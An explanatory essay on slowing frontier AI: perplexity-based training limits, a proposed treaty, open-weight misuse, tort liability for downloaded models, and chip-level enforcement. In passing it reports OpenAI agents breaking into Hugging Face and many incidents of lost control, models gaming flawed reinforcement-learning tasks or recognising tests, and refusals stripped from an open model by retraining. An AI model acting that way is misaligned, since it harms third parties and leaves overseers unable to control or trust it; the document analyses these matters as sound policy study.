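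The training limit is also very low. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than three times what the treaty would allow. The ban would begin with the treaty, because the drafters think the danger is already clear, and would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. They think this could take decades. They don't expect governments to sign soon, and they set out smaller steps that could lead to the full agreement.

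### Perplexity as a speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would tighten or loosen according to evidence, and could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

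A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the three tokens that come next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, which here is 4. The model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

A better model might give each of the three words a probability of 1/2. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two words. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower for better models. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

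In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) explains why he thinks a number as simple as perplexity measures something important. Prediction is equivalent to compression. A model with a perplexity of 4 can store text in two bits per token, and one with a perplexity of 2 needs only one bit. Working out what a program does or how a proof goes helps a model predict the next line. Pachocki regards most other techniques in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training models to predict.

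He expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

OpenAI also published scores for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, it would take eleven months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68. At the recent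 rate, it would take less than seven weeks, so a small mistake in setting the limit would have little effect on when companies reached it, but they would have very little warning as they approached it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change may be partly an accident of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the acceleration.

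A bigger difficulty is connecting the number to what a model can do, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Altman and Brockman also haven't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

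### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit based on loss misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, and loss measures its prediction error. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore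 have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models had become far more useful. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Second, a company could easily cheat. Kaplan argues that it could change its training so that a model scored worse without becoming any weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read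 the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little to bring out hidden abilities.

Honest companies can also get perplexity figures that are hard to compare, because their models split text into tokens differently. If a model treats the word "unlocked" as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If it splits the word into "un" and "locked" and gives each part a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity per token is only 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore look closer to any limit. This problem, at least, is fairly easy to solve. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text and calculate perplexity per character instead of per token.

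Third, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. A badly designed task can reward a model for cheating or ignoring instructions. Anthropic says it trains models in thousands of environments, and that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models behave worse without making them much less capable.

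Larsen and his co-authors, who belong to the group behind Plan A, share several of these concerns. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build something smarter. They still support a perplexity limit if an independent body runs it. They expect that companies could amend the limit when someone finds a loophole, and that getting rivals to accept any common limit would make it easier to agree on the next one.

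Kaplan doesn't reject perplexity either, but he wants to track three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has tried to measure something close to the last of these. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is a much closer measure than perplexity of the automated development that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories worry about. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and a company near an agreed limit would have a reason to credit more of the work to its staff. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' would help with this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s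 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the plan among Amodei's principles for legislation, alongside a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

### What a slowdown would do to open models

Under a perplexity limit, a company could still publish the weights of any model that met the limit. Outsiders could check such a model more easily than a closed one, because anyone with the weights can run the test. But Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning applies to anyone who downloads the model as well as to its developer. OpenAI's researchers used that kind of training to remove gpt-oss's refusals and improve its skills in biology. A limit on pretraining would not stop a criminal group from trying the same with a published model.

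MIRI's treaty would do far more, because a ban on training models above 10^24 FLOP would also prevent anyone from publishing new ones above that level. Its rule on clusters would also bring some large models that are already public under inspection. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need at least 18 H100s even when compressed to four bits per weight, two more than the limit of 16. GLM-5.3 would fit on ten at eight bits per weight, so the chips' owner wouldn't have to register anything.

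The treaty's limit on further training would hardly affect misuse. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model for 10,000 steps to restore its biological knowledge, they used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The treaty would allow nearly 8,000 times that amount.

Plan A works mainly through large data centres and the supply of new chips, so it would not stop someone with a gaming computer and a small model. It calls for open research, but a company can publish its methods or let inspectors study its models without giving everyone the weights. The data-centre bill doesn't deal with weights. It might make computing power more expensive to rent, but that would affect law-abiding hosts and their customers more than a thief using someone else's machines.

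A slowdown could also remove the gap between open and closed models. In AISI's July tests, open models were four to seven months behind. If the leading companies stopped at an agreed limit and everyone else continued, the best open models would probably reach that limit within a year. The leaders' customers would then have no better models than the open ones for finding and repairing weaknesses, and defenders would lose the preparation time that AISI describes. Open-model developers could still reach the limit if it applied to them too.

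Buterin would welcome part of this, since he fears a single company or country getting far ahead. Plan A deliberately allows more companies to catch up, for similar reasons. But the best open models would in time reach the limit too, so the choice of limit is very important for preventing misuse. OpenAI would choose its first limit according to whether people can still monitor AI. A model that is easy to monitor inside a company could still teach someone who downloads it how to make a virus. A slowdown would therefore need a separate test for publishing weights.

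### Cheating, armies and timing

Any agreement to slow down rewards whoever secretly breaks it. Kokotajlo replies that cheating on Plan A would be hard to hide, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. He thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the companies working in the open. The necessary equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. If he is right about the 99%, his argument is strong for projects that need enormous numbers of chips, but weaker for criminals, who can do harm with a model that somebody else trained and a tiny share of the remaining 1%.

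MIRI's draft treaty would go further and let members act against any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. This would make cheating riskier for the cheater. It could also lead to a serious conflict if a government misread its rival's activity, so the treaty would need very reliable inspection.

OpenAI's proposal has no comparable protection so far. In September OpenAI promised to start a voluntary safety-standards effort with other leading laboratories, with or without government support. Perhaps a few American companies could watch one another closely enough for that to work. Moonshot and Z.ai would have much less reason to join, because they are behind and could use the time to catch up.

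Buterin's objection to safety laws, that governments will exempt their militaries, also applies here. Altman and Brockman observe that countries increasingly regard the most capable AI as vital to their security. A limit on training has one advantage over a rule about releases, because a company that obeyed it could not build a stronger model for anyone, including the army. But an agreement between companies would not bind an army that trained its own model.

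Plan A and the MIRI treaty deal with this more directly by requiring governments to inspect each other. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to stay in the agreement if it knew the other's army was exempt, so both have a strong reason to refuse exemptions. But without exemptions, each would have to open some of its most secret facilities, which makes the agreement hard to reach. Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at only 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

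Supporters of faster progress reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity, and think a slowdown would delay new medicines and economic growth for no good reason. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. He argues that even if AI stayed at its present level, people would spend twenty years learning to use it, and the changes would be as large as those from the internet.

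A more technical worry is that progress may pile up during a pause, which Larsen and his co-authors call an overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better methods they weren't allowed to use, and AI could improve very suddenly when the limit ended, or if somebody broke it or stole the methods. Larsen and his co-authors reply that a pause is still worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good, and that governments could lift the limits gradually. They would also restrict research into better pretraining. MIRI's treaty would ban that research too, though inspectors would find new ideas much harder to detect than new data centres.

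Waiting for better evidence may be the bigger mistake. Pachocki expects the main methods for checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models improve, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. The companies could therefore reach OpenAI's first limit just as it became harder to tell whether they had met the conditions for crossing it. Open weights are another reason not to delay, because if a slowdown began in 2028, people would still have copies of every open model published by then.

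## Does liability reach people who run downloaded models?

A slowdown would not remove the copies of open models that people already have, but anyone injured by those people can still sue them, and may be able to sue others who made the injury possible. Because liability doesn't depend on controlling the weights, Buterin and other supporters of open models see it as a way to discourage misuse without restricting release. However, the injured person has to find a defendant who is legally responsible and can afford to pay.

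### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law lets people claim compensation for injuries even when they have no contract with the person who caused them. Most claims are for negligence. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers lasting harm because surgeons have to postpone an operation. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove four things:

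1. The defendant had a duty to take care. A California Legislature analysis describes that state's general rule, under which everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.
2. The defendant breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. The breach caused the injury, and the connection between them is not too remote.
4. The patient suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

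Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives dynamite and a pet tiger as examples. Someone who blasts rock must pay for injuries from flying rubble even if they took every reasonable precaution, because the law considers blasting abnormally dangerous. The injured person would still have to prove that the defendant caused the harm.

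Causation is the hardest part of a claim against a developer, because a criminal made the final decision. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between an earlier mistake and the injury, unless the crime was the very thing the defendant should have guarded against. In 1954 California's Supreme Court ruled that a driver who had left the key in her car did not have to compensate a man whom the thief ran into. A year later it reached the opposite conclusion about the owner of a bulldozer left unlocked overnight on a mesa. Some drunk young men had started the bulldozer, found they couldn't stop it and abandoned it to roll downhill. The court thought the owner should have expected people to meddle with such a machine, and that it was exceptionally dangerous in unskilled hands.

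A developer would argue that its model is more like the car. The patient would compare it to the bulldozer, and could point out that everyone in the industry knows how easily people remove refusals. Tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss could help either side. Good results would suggest that the developer took care, but releasing the model after bad results would show that it knew about the danger.

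### Why a user with $50,000 has little to lose

The user is much easier to hold liable. Someone who deliberately attacks a hospital has plainly breached a duty, and altering the model first is no defence. But an injured patient who sues and wins gets no compensation if the user can't pay.

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this weakens deterrence. Someone who owns $30,000 can't pay more than that, so a $100,000 judgment is no more of a threat to them than a $30,000 one. The gap can be enormous when a model could cause a disaster. Suppose a user with $50,000 does something that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in harm:

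Expected harm to others: $1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

User's expected payment: $50,000 ÷ 1,000 = $50

A $1,000 precaution that removed the risk would save other people $1 million on average but save the user only $50, so the user would have no financial reason to take it.

Now suppose that the victims sue a developer that could pay the full $1 billion, but courts hold it liable in only one case in ten:

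Developer's expected payment: $1 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 = $100,000

This developer would pay $50,000 to remove the risk but not $500,000, although even the larger sum is half the expected harm.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes between defendants who can't pay and those who aren't caught, which earlier writers had often treated as the same problem. Larger awards help only with the second. If a court multiplied the developer's damages by ten, a one-in-ten chance of owing $10 billion would restore the full $1 million incentive, provided the developer had $10 billion. The same increase wouldn't change the user's incentive, because the user would still lose at most $50,000. Many people who run downloaded models are also hard to find. If investigators identify the user only one time in ten, the expected payment falls to $5.

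Shavell found that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability does. Someone who takes proper care isn't liable under negligence, so the user would spend up to $50 on that care. Under strict liability, a precaution that halved the risk would save the user only $25, and neither amount will pay for much safety.

Prison can deter people who have no money, which is why Shavell also considers criminal penalties. Police still have to find the offender, and the investigators of the South Korean bank attacks had little more than a dubious résumé and a list of internet addresses. Shavell also proposes holding someone else liable, as the law holds employers liable for their employees. This reduces risk if the other person has money and can control what the offender does. Developers often have money, but they give up most of their control when they publish the weights.

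### What changes in Europe on December 9

The European Union is about to make software companies easier to sue. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defect, even if the manufacturer took care. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. If an AI system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, it can be enough to show that it is likely, unless the company proves otherwise.

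The directive applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after December 9, 2026. Member countries must pass national laws to implement it by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Not every country will be ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out too early for the new rules to cover them, even if someone downloads them next year, because coverage depends on the date of first supply. The EU's 1985 directive continues to apply to older products.

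Liability most clearly reaches companies that deploy models. Under the directive, a company that puts its own name on an AI product counts as its manufacturer, even if it built the product on someone else's free model. But the directive covers only certain losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

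Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. If the attack on the South Korean banks had happened in Europe, the banks could not have claimed anything. The people whose information the attacker exposed could not have claimed either, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't qualify, so they would have had to rely on data protection law.

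To win a claim against the developer, the patient also has to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect in foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a tired worker's mistake, but it is doubtful whether it includes a crime. One passage of the directive on foreseeable use refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

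Under another rule, a company can't reduce its liability for a defective product by blaming a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw. This would help a victim whose heating system had such a flaw sue its manufacturer, but it wouldn't make the hacker's AI model a defective product.

### The exception for open-source software

The European Parliament and Council exempted free and open-source software from liability for defects if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who trains a small model and puts it on Hugging Face would normally qualify, as would most nonprofits. If a business then builds the model into something it sells, the business, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects.

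The exemption doesn't cover every free release, because a company can supply a product free of charge and still be acting commercially. Moonshot gives away Kimi K3's weights, but it also sells subscriptions, and its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, so a court could well decide that the release was part of its business. The licence might also be too restrictive to count as open-source, since the directive describes open-source software as software that anyone is free to run, change and redistribute. A court would also have to decide whether a file of weights is software at all, because the directive excludes mere information.

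Even then, a developer could escape liability if someone else altered the model. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Moonshot could argue that its model refused to help with attacks until someone else retrained it. The defence is weaker for a company that keeps control of its product, for example through the ability to update it. The operator of a closed model clearly has that control, but a court might decide that an open model's developer gave it up by releasing the weights.

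Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the new version. That would cover a company selling a model with its refusals removed. It would probably not cover a hobbyist who uploads such a model for free, or a criminal who keeps the altered copy. The victim could sue the criminal under ordinary national law, but would again face the problem of finding them and collecting the money.

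Victims can also claim against whoever imported a product from outside the EU. A European company that sells access to a Chinese model might count as its importer. If someone downloads the weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer to sue.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. Businesses could also have claimed under it, for any loss that their national law recognised. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and nothing has replaced it.

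Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal. Others are opposed, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described a split among the parties that usually support the Commission's president. A revived directive would make it easier to prove a case against a known company, but wouldn't help identify someone running a model at home.

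### American statutes and lawsuits

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The act therefore covers someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and loses control of it.

Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was more at fault. After an attack like the one on the hospital, the developer of an open model would blame the person who retrained the model and chose the target, so it would not need to claim that the AI acted alone.

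The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs or missing warnings. A deployer that substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to start a case against a Chinese laboratory, though a winning plaintiff might still have to collect the money in China. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

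Meanwhile, state governments are using older laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

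The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares, so it doesn't have to prove negligence towards a particular victim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI has told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would start at about $400,000. A court could count them differently, but the orders and the loss of profits probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

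A victory for California would reveal little about liability for open weights, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers and no outsider came between the developer and the harm. The same is true of many incidents in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which that group and three other nonprofits have brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

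Florida's case might be a more useful precedent. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) says that the state's June lawsuit includes negligence and strict liability claims. A ruling on those claims could clarify how much care a developer owes the public. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT and can change it, and a court might expect much less of a company that no longer controls its model.

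### Download sites and cloud companies

An injured person could also sue the website that distributed the model. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating websites as the publisher of material that others upload. It is unclear whether this protection covers a model that someone later uses in a cyberattack. Under the new EU directive, putting free software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially. A site that sells products to consumers can be liable if it makes them appear to be its own and can't promptly name a responsible company in the EU.

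Liability could lead sites to remove models that their makers advertise for crime, but someone who alters a model at home doesn't need to upload it again.

A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know that its customer is running a language model. A victim would have a better case if the company had ignored warnings, such as repeated complaints about attacks from the same account. The risk of such claims would encourage cloud companies to check customers' identities and investigate complaints. These measures would work equally well for an altered model, because the company only has to notice what the customer is doing to other people. They would not affect anyone who owns enough hardware to run the model.

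### Weil's proposal and the free release

Weil thinks liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI because it would make developers pay for the risks they impose on others. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he criticizes current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for seldom allowing courts to award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages much easier to obtain.

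The second change addresses catastrophes so severe that nobody could collect compensation afterward. The damages could exceed everything the developer owns, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes to "pull forward" the expected cost of such a catastrophe. When a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well.

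Suppose a developer's conduct creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The same conduct also creates a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss that ends up in court. If the court awards $1 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer's expected payment is also $10 million.

Developers would also have to buy liability insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Harvard's announcement of a talk by Weil, says the required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This addresses Shavell's problem, since the insurer would have the money to pay a large award and would want to know how safe the model was before setting a price.

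Weil recognises that companies might learn to avoid near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he replies that courts should set higher punitive damages for the kinds of harm that decrease most when catastrophic risk decreases. That makes sense in principle, but a court would need to estimate how closely a small accident is related to a disaster that has never happened.

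Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less from the courts. They see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments write proper regulations. Weil (2024) responds to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

The proposal suits a company that sells access to its own model but fits badly when a small laboratory gives its weights away. Fair insurance against the earlier 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in harm would cost $1 million, which a university group without customers probably couldn't pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

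Insurance also works best when the insurer can see how careful its customer is. In Shavell's 1986 model, people who must be fully insured take no care if the insurer can't observe them, because the insurer will pay for any harm they cause. An insurer could inspect a developer's tests before release, but it couldn't observe what thousands of strangers did with their copies afterwards. Cancelling the policy wouldn't end the risk either, since the copies would remain.

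Punitive damages after a near miss are also less useful when the model is open. They give the developer of a closed model a reason to repair the model that everyone uses, but the developer of an open model can improve only the next version. With open models, investigators may never find out which model was involved.

Finally, someone would have to stop developers from publishing models without insurance. A government could require proof of insurance before release, but it would then be checking who may publish, which supporters of liability hoped to avoid. The scheme would not cover Chinese laboratories unless China joined it.

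Weil's plan could still strongly affect Meta, Nvidia and other rich companies that publish weights in the United States. They would most likely respond by publishing fewer weights, because withholding them is the easiest way to protect themselves from liability. Rules that put real pressure on the developers of open models could therefore restrict release almost as much as a ban would.

### Making the owners of hacked equipment pay

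Buterin's idea of making owners liable for equipment that an AI hacks could apply to ordinary cyberattacks as well as catastrophes. If an intruder used a company's poorly protected servers to attack the hospital, the patient could sue the company. A patient can already sue for negligence, but the company will argue that a criminal caused the harm, and Buterin's rule would remove that defense.

Holding the equipment's owner liable is the one form of liability that works equally well whoever has the weights. The patient doesn't have to know which model the attacker used, who built it or whether someone had altered it. The owner can be found and can often pay. A company with $200 million that runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of its machines causing $1 billion in harm expects to pay $200,000. That is 4,000 times as much as the user in the earlier example and twice as much as the developer. The company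 can also reduce the risk, for instance by installing security updates.

The obvious objection is that the rule makes victims pay. Hugging Face did nothing to provoke OpenAI's agents in July, but if the agents had used its servers to attack others, the company could have faced lawsuits on top of the damage to its own systems. In the case against OpenAI, the California Attorney General takes the opposite view to Buterin's and argues that people with connected computers "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of protecting themselves against unsafe experiments.

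Legislators could meet part of the objection by making owners liable only for careless security. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw as well as stolen credentials, so even a careful company might not have kept them out. The law could also let owners who pay recover the money from the attacker, or from the developer if its agents carried out the attack. That right would be valuable against OpenAI but almost worthless against an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model. In that case, either the careless owner or the injured patient must bear the loss, and the owner was better able to prevent the harm.

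Small public services are a harder case. A rural water company may have too little money to pay a large claim or replace its old equipment, and its customers would bear the cost of either. Grants for better security would probably help more than lawsuits. The rule would also do little to stop someone who used a model to design a virus and grew it in their own laboratory, since they wouldn't need to take over anyone else's equipment.

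### Which holders liability deters

Liability influences law-abiding businesses most. A company that builds a downloaded model into a product in Europe will soon be responsible for the model's defects, even if the original developer is exempt. It therefore has a reason to test the model, keep its safeguards and buy insurance. Its lawyers will probably prefer a supplier that promises to share the cost of any claim, which gives closed models a small advantage.

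Hosting companies also have assets and customers to protect, and the EU directive treats those that sell access under their own name as manufacturers. Holding them liable would make it harder for attackers like the one in South Korea to get access through a reseller, though some would move to a less careful host or download the model instead.

The threat of liability may make a private person with a house and a steady income more careful, at least when the possible harm is similar in size to what they could lose. It does little to prevent a billion-dollar disaster, and it depends on someone tracing the harm to a machine that no company monitors.

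Criminal groups already risk prison, so the possibility of also owing damages hardly matters to them. Liability can affect them only indirectly, through the companies whose machines they rent or break into.

States have a further protection, because courts in one country generally can't hear claims against another country's government, and the exceptions are narrow. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by an American living in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The law allowed claims only for wrongs committed entirely within the United States, and the court found that this one had begun abroad. A victim of Kimsuky, the North Korean group that runs its models offline, would face the same difficulty.

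## Can chips be built to enforce a slowdown?

A lawsuit works only if a court can find the defendant and has power over them. A chip designed to stop working unless its permission is renewed would stop wherever it was and whoever owned it. Buterin's soft pause depends on such chips. Governments that agreed on a slowdown could use simpler mechanisms to check each other's compliance. Engineers have already built many of the parts, but the checks that Nvidia and the US Congress are now working on would only show where a chip is and could not switch it off.

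### Finding out where a chip is

The simplest measure is a register of chips. Manufacturers already give chips serial numbers, so a government could require sellers to record each buyer and address, and require owners to report any later sale. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips in a data centre. The government would know whom to contact when it wants a slowdown, but only if owners report honestly. A company that has secretly resold its chips can keep reporting the old address until someone visits.

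Location verification relies on physics instead. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km in the glass fibre that carries most internet traffic, and no signal can travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and sends the result back. The server measures how long this took:

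Greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server and the chip's approved data centre are both in Singapore, and the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. If the signal went through fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 2 ÷ 2 = 200 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, and a signal through fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. (A careful checker would assume the speed of light in air, in case the owner used a radio link. The limit is then 300 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.)

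An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence of smuggling, because the network may be busy. Every extra 0.1 milliseconds adds 10 km to the farthest distance the chip could be, so checkers need trusted servers close to the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a web page that defends the American bill of that name, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the border.

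The random number stops the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, described cryptographic challenges of this kind in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then answer the challenges while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

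Location verification needs little new hardware. Its supporters say working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that a software update would be enough to add it. Two sources said Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### Checking and limiting what chips do

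Governments that capped training would also need evidence of what chips had computed, because a chip in an approved location could still be training a forbidden model. Modern AI chips already provide a little of this evidence through remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own configuration and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a machine.

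Proving what happened in a training run is harder. One method would have chips regularly record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The developer would keep copies of the weights and the training data, so that inspectors could later repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the fingerprint matches. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a secret run had used 1% of the chips in a data centre, and inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have about a 5% chance of missing them all (0.99^300). But this works only in data centres that the inspectors know about.

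*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious design. A second processor alongside the AI chip would monitor its work and check it against agreed rules, and an enclosure that responds to tampering would protect both. The rules could change without anyone replacing the hardware, so governments might begin by limiting the size of training runs and later require certain safety tests as well. The processor's design would be open to inspection, which matters if rival countries are to trust it. Manufacturers would still have to develop and test this hardware, whereas remote attestation is already on the market.

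Another approach limits how chips work together. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examines a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance. A buyer would not be able to combine many small groups into a supercomputer.

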